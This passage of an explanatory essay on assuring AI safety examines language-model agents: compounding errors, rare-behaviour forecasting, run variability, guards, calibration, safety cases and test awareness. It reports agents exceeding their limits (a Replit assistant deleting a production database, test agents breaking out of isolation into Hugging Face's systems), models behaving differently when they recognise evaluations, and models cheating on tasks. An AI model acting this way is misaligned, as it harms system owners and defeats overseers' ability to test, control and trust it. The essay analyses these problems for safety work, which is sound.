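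For now, it is fair to conclude that Waymo's cars have crashed far less often than human drivers on the city streets where they operate, and that chance or reporting differences cannot plausibly explain the gap. This record does not extend to freeways, snow, other companies or the next software release. On deaths, the most useful figure to publish next would be the number of fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, compared with an agreed human benchmark for the same streets.

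## Do these methods carry over to language models and agents?

Waymo's software has one job and an operating domain that can be drawn on a map, whereas a large language model has no single job or fixed domain. It is a neural network that takes in a text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. If the program also carries out commands in the text, such as running code or moving a robot's arm, and adds the results to the text, the model becomes an agent. An agent is a cognitive system in the full sense because it also acts.

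A university can log who crosses its shuttle bus's route to learn what the bus is likely to encounter. A log of last month's requests to a general-purpose assistant is a less complete guide to future use, because customers keep finding new uses. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover such a model's capabilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand. A supplier may also change its model without notifying the companies that build on it.

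The outputs are also open-ended. Thousands of programs may solve the same problem correctly, and a summary can be partly right, whereas a detector either reports a pedestrian or doesn't. Lee and colleagues note that evaluators often have no fixed right answer and have to rely on expert opinion or comparison with an existing system.

### Random choices and long tasks

A language model usually picks each token at random according to the computed probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the program always takes the most probable token, yet the answers still vary because servers group requests differently each time. This causes small rounding differences, which can change which token ranks first when two have nearly equal probabilities. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that repeated runs of a coding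 agent often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then led to different solutions.

Small error rates matter more when a task has many steps. Suppose an agent needs 100 steps, and each has a 1 percent chance of a mistake that ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, the agent succeeds with probability

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

To succeed nine times in ten, it could make only one such mistake in about 950 steps.

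Real agents may do better than this. An agent that notices and repairs nine mistakes in ten has an effective error rate of 0.1 percent per step, and succeeds 90 percent of the time. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) observes that mistakes also cluster, because a confused agent tends to stay confused. If all the mistakes occur in one task out of ten, and each step of that task has a 10 percent chance of going wrong, the average error rate is still 1 percent per step, but the agent completes the other nine tasks. Clustering therefore helps an agent that needs every step to be right, whereas it made the pedestrian detector more dangerous because the car needed only one good picture out of three.

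Khanal and colleagues tested ten open-source models on 396 tasks that would take a person from a few minutes to more than two hours. The average share of the work completed fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing. An agent's error rate per step in one kind of work is therefore a poor predictor of its success in another.

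### Proving something about every text

A proof about a language model would have to cover every text in some set, as a proof about an image classifier covers every image in a region. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 texts of just 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, try every text in the set.

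There are just as many possible images as texts, but a verifier with access to the weights can check a whole region of images at once by enclosing it between bounds. This is useful because a slightly brighter picture normally shows the same thing. Text has no such small changes, because even replacing one letter can reverse an instruction, as when "now" becomes "not". Developers could limit how quickly a model's output changes with the numbers that represent its input, but Agarwal and colleagues argue that such limits become too loose over many layers. Tight limits would also stop the model from shifting its attention sharply from one word to another, which it needs to do. Many important requirements, such as giving only safe medical advice, cannot be written as a program.

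Agarwal and colleagues, whose paper appeared in October 2026, try to replace the model with something easier to analyse. A weighted automaton has a finite number of states and a weight for each move between them. To find the weight of a text, one multiplies the weights along each path that produces the text and adds up the paths. In the simplest case there is one state, from which the automaton writes "a" with probability 0.5, writes "b" with probability 0.3 or stops with probability 0.2. The probability that it never writes "b" is

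0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5² × 0.2 + … = 0.2/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

This short calculation covers infinitely many texts, which is the attraction of the method.

To get from a model to an automaton, they first show that one attention layer, the part of a language model that combines information from earlier tokens, can be computed as a pair of running totals. They then build a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each cell contains the model's output for that beginning and ending combined. If the table has rank r, meaning that all its rows can be constructed from r of them, an automaton with r states reproduces the table exactly. Otherwise, an automaton can approximate the table, with a bound on the error.

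The table is far too large in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and beginnings and endings of only two tokens each, it has about 6 × 10^18 cells. The construction also covers only one layer, while real models have dozens. Agarwal and colleagues have not tried it on a real model.

They also propose a statistical test of whether a model's outputs follow nearly the same distribution as a given automaton. The number of samples needed again grows exponentially with text length. Even a successful test would provide little evidence about rare behaviour. If the total difference between the two distributions is at most 0.01, the model could still produce a forbidden kind of text 0.5 percent of the time when the automaton never does. The work is best read as a theoretical explanation of why the problem is hard.

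### Forecasting rare behaviour

Testers can still sample a language model's outputs and apply the zero-failure rule, but popular models receive billions of requests. A behaviour that occurs once in a million requests would appear a thousand times in a billion, and ruling out that rate takes three million tests without a failure.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such behaviour from far fewer queries. A model's answer to a query is random, so two queries may both get harmless answers in a test even if one has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer and the other has a 1 in a billion chance. Their method measures these chances instead of counting passes and failures.

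1. Collect a sample of queries, say 1,000, from the kind of use in question.
2. For each query, estimate the probability p that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Testers can run the query many times, or calculate p directly from the model's token probabilities if they are interested in one specific output.
3. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which is higher for more dangerous queries.
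4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score at least ψ.
5. To forecast the most dangerous query among n, set S = 1/n, read ψ off the line and convert it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the sample looks like. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which produces a straight line.

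Suppose the tenth most dangerous of 1,000 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ (1 in a million) and the most dangerous has a probability of 10⁻⁴ (1 in 10,000). A tenfold increase in the number of queries has then divided the exponent by 1.5. If the scores follow a straight line, each further tenfold increase divides it by 1.5 again.

| Number of queries | Probability for the most dangerous query | Basis |
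|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

An ordinary test that ran each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly find no harmful answers. From the forecast, the developer learns that a harmful answer is a realistic possibility at 100,000 queries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude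 and underestimated the danger 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the new method. In a smaller experiment with repeated sampling, the new method predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time, and it was correct in 75 percent of cases.

The method gets more information out of each query than a pass-or-fail test, but it relies on assumptions about queries nobody has tried. The line is based on only ten scores, so a different random sample can give a noticeably different forecast. If one query in 50,000 contains an unusual phrase that reliably produces the behaviour, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain no such query, and the forecast cannot account for it. The experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, and the later queries always came from the same source as the test queries, whereas real attackers change their requests when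 the first ones fail. The forecasts are therefore more useful as early warnings than as evidence that a model is safe.

### Running the same agent again

Most reports of an agent's performance give the share of tasks it completed in a single run. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 software problems, for 60,000 runs in all. Each agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Many announced improvements are no larger than 2 points, but the researchers calculated that detecting a real 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point improvement about 36.

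The average also doesn't show whether an agent that has solved a problem once will solve it again, which users need to know. The table covers two of the agents Bjarnason and colleagues tested. The last column is the average success rate raised to the fifth power, which would be the chance of five successes in a row if all problems were equally hard.

| Agent | One attempt | At least one success in five | Five successes in five | Five in five if problems were equally hard |
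|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 10.3% |

Both agents were far more consistent than you would expect from the last column, because they solved some problems nearly every time and others almost never. But for many problems, the result depended on chance.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent using a Sonnet model passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them every time. On a common set of 50 tasks, the share with varying results ranged from 18 to 46 percent, depending on the model. An average score can be stable even when results on individual tasks vary a great deal. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of GLM-5.1 whose overall scores had a standard deviation of less than 1 point out of 100, although 16 of the 32 test cases passed in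 some runs and failed in others.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study. It tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each five times on 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench. Accuracy rose a lot over that period, but the study's combined measure of reliability improved only slightly. The agents handled tool failures and changes in the format of returned data well, but many were sensitive to rewording the instructions without changing their meaning.

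Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An agent that succeeds every time scores 1, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so a weak model can look very consistent. This may partly explain why smaller models often did as well as larger ones on this measure, although Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways. The plain counts in the other studies also show that capable agents are inconsistent, so that finding doesn't depend on the formula.

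### Checks and permissions

A guard needs a clear rule for recognising a bad output, and such a rule exists for some uses of language models. A small, conventional program can check a mathematical proof line by line, however the model found it. A compiler and a set of tests can reject faulty code, though code that passes may contain errors the tests don't cover. If a model steers a robot, a conventional guard can limit speed and force as it would for any other controller. No comparable rule exists for legal advice or a market analysis, so the checker would have to be a person or another language model. A second model is a guard with learned perception, and it may make the same mistakes as the first.

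Engineers can also limit what an agent can do. An agent that may read a database but not change it cannot delete it, whatever text it produces. Rabanser and colleagues mention a case in which a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. The instruction was only part of the model's input, whereas withholding permission to delete the database would have stopped the deletion. Like a geofence, such limits also restrict useful work.

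The Simplex argument holds whatever the learned controller does, but only if every action passes through the guard. A capable agent that can write and run code may find a way around the guard. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in supposedly isolated environments broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), published in November, concludes that the company should not rely on isolation alone. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and has its strongest models try to break out of isolation so that engineers can find the weaknesses. Like any test, these exercises can reveal weaknesses but cannot show that none remain. Bloomfield and Rushby's requirement that a guard be simple enough to assure is harder to meet when the guard is a modern computer network.

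### Does a model know when it is wrong?

An agent that could identify its doubtful answers could pass them to a person. The simplest way to test whether an agent can do this is to have it rate its own confidence. Rabanser and colleagues had each agent do so after every task and compared the ratings with the results.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. But the agents' ability to tell their successes from their failures improved only on the customer service tasks, not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse at this than older ones.

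This second ability matters more for deciding what to check. Suppose an agent fails at 200 of 1,000 tasks, and its owner can pay someone to check only 200 of the 1,000 answers. If the agent's confidence is unrelated to its failures, checking the 200 least confident answers will catch about 40 failures, even if the agent is well calibrated. If the agent is less confident in every failure than in any success, checking those 200 answers will catch all 200 failures.

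Some apparent overconfidence came from errors in the tests, since an agent that correctly reports solving a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50 customer service tasks, and when Rabanser and colleagues removed these tasks, calibration improved for almost every agent.

The evidence is still limited to two benchmarks, one of which has only 26 usable tasks. The agents also gave their ratings after finishing, which is too late if the task involved sending money or deleting files. Developers can instead run an agent several times and treat disagreement between the runs as a warning, but the runs may all make the same mistake, as the members of an ensemble can.

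### Safety cases for frontier models

Since other evidence is incomplete, several groups have proposed that developers of the most capable models write safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that these developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie a safety case to a given deployment context. That context is hard to specify for a general-purpose model, because people may use the model for almost anything.

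One way around this is to argue that the model cannot cause a certain kind of harm in any context. Lee and colleagues describe a template for making this argument about cyberattacks. If testers with good tools and plenty of time cannot get a model to carry out an attack, then users probably cannot either, and nobody has to predict what users will ask. The argument gets weaker as models improve, and it assumes that the model performed as well as it could during the tests.

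Another way is to compare the new model with existing ones and argue that it adds little risk. This is easier to support with evidence, but as Lee and colleagues note, the existing systems often never had a formal safety assessment. A series of such comparisons could therefore let the risk grow a little with each release.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026 after the Hugging Face attack, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Safety engineers have traditionally written safety cases for finished products, so applying them during training is a considerable change. But a model that can attack another company's computers during training or testing is already a hazard.

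The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines. Under the guidelines, developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and monitor runs with a system that can pause them automatically. The guidelines do not cover deployment. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

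By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. Its own advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. This oversight is less independent than review by the separate assessors Bloomfield and Rushby recommend.

### When the component responds to the test

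All of these arguments use test results, but a language model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported how often a model's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated. The rate rose from 2 to 20.6 percent in one experimental training run. They also found evidence that this awareness makes models less likely to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. A model may therefore do well on a test partly because it recognised that it was being tested.

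Conventional software can also behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and reduce their pollution until the test was over. Engineers wrote that deception deliberately, and others could find it in the code. A language model can learn to behave this way in training without anyone intending it, and nobody can find the behaviour by reading the model's weights.

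Let r be the share of tests that the model recognises. The rate of bad behaviour that testers observe is

r × (rate when aware) + (1 − r) × (rate when unaware).

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and never mistakes real use for a test. If r, the share of tests it recognises, is 20.6 percent, the true rate of misbehaviour in use is 1/0.794, or about 1.26, times the rate observed in tests, which is a small error by the standards of this field. If r is 99 percent, the true rate is 100 times the observed one. If r is 100 percent, the model passes every test regardless of how it behaves in use, so no number of clean results is evidence of good behaviour in use.

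The problem may already be worse than the 20.6 percent figure indicates, because that figure counts only what the model wrote down, and a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. Models also probably recognise some tests more often than others. A scenario that gives an agent an obvious chance to break a rule looks more like a test than a request to fix a spreadsheet does, so the tests that matter most may be the easiest to recognise.

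Developers can build tests from real requests, which should make the tests harder to recognise, though imitating a whole company's computer network convincingly is difficult. They can also measure a model's awareness of being tested and refuse to rely on a test if that awareness is too high. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend this, with thresholds that would block further progress. The measurement works only if models write down what they notice. If training penalised a model for mentioning tests, the model might learn to stop mentioning them while still recognising them. The guidelines therefore also recommend hiding a model's reasoning from the automated graders that reward it during training.

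The most direct remedy is to collect data from real use, where the model has no test to recognise. OpenAI says it now monitors its frontier models in most settings, including every internal use that involves tools. But as with driverless cars, a developer cannot wait for an irreversible failure to happen. Guards and limited permissions are better for such failures, because they don't depend on the model behaving as it did in the test.

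Models can also spoil a test by cheating. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would need) that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026 it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. More runs would not settle which estimate is right, because the estimates differ in what counts as a success.

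How to count runs in which the model cheated depends on what the figure is for. Someone who wants to hand work to the model should count them as failures, since a program that passes its tests without doing the job is useless. But if the aim is to find out how dangerous the model could be, counting them as failures may understate its abilities, because cheating on a task doesn't show that the model was unable to do it honestly.

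The Hugging Face attack was a more extreme case. METR investigated it and reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked. OpenAI has since isolated its research systems more strictly. This should make testing safer, but a network without live internet access is less like the settings where people will use the model, and probably easier to recognise as a test.
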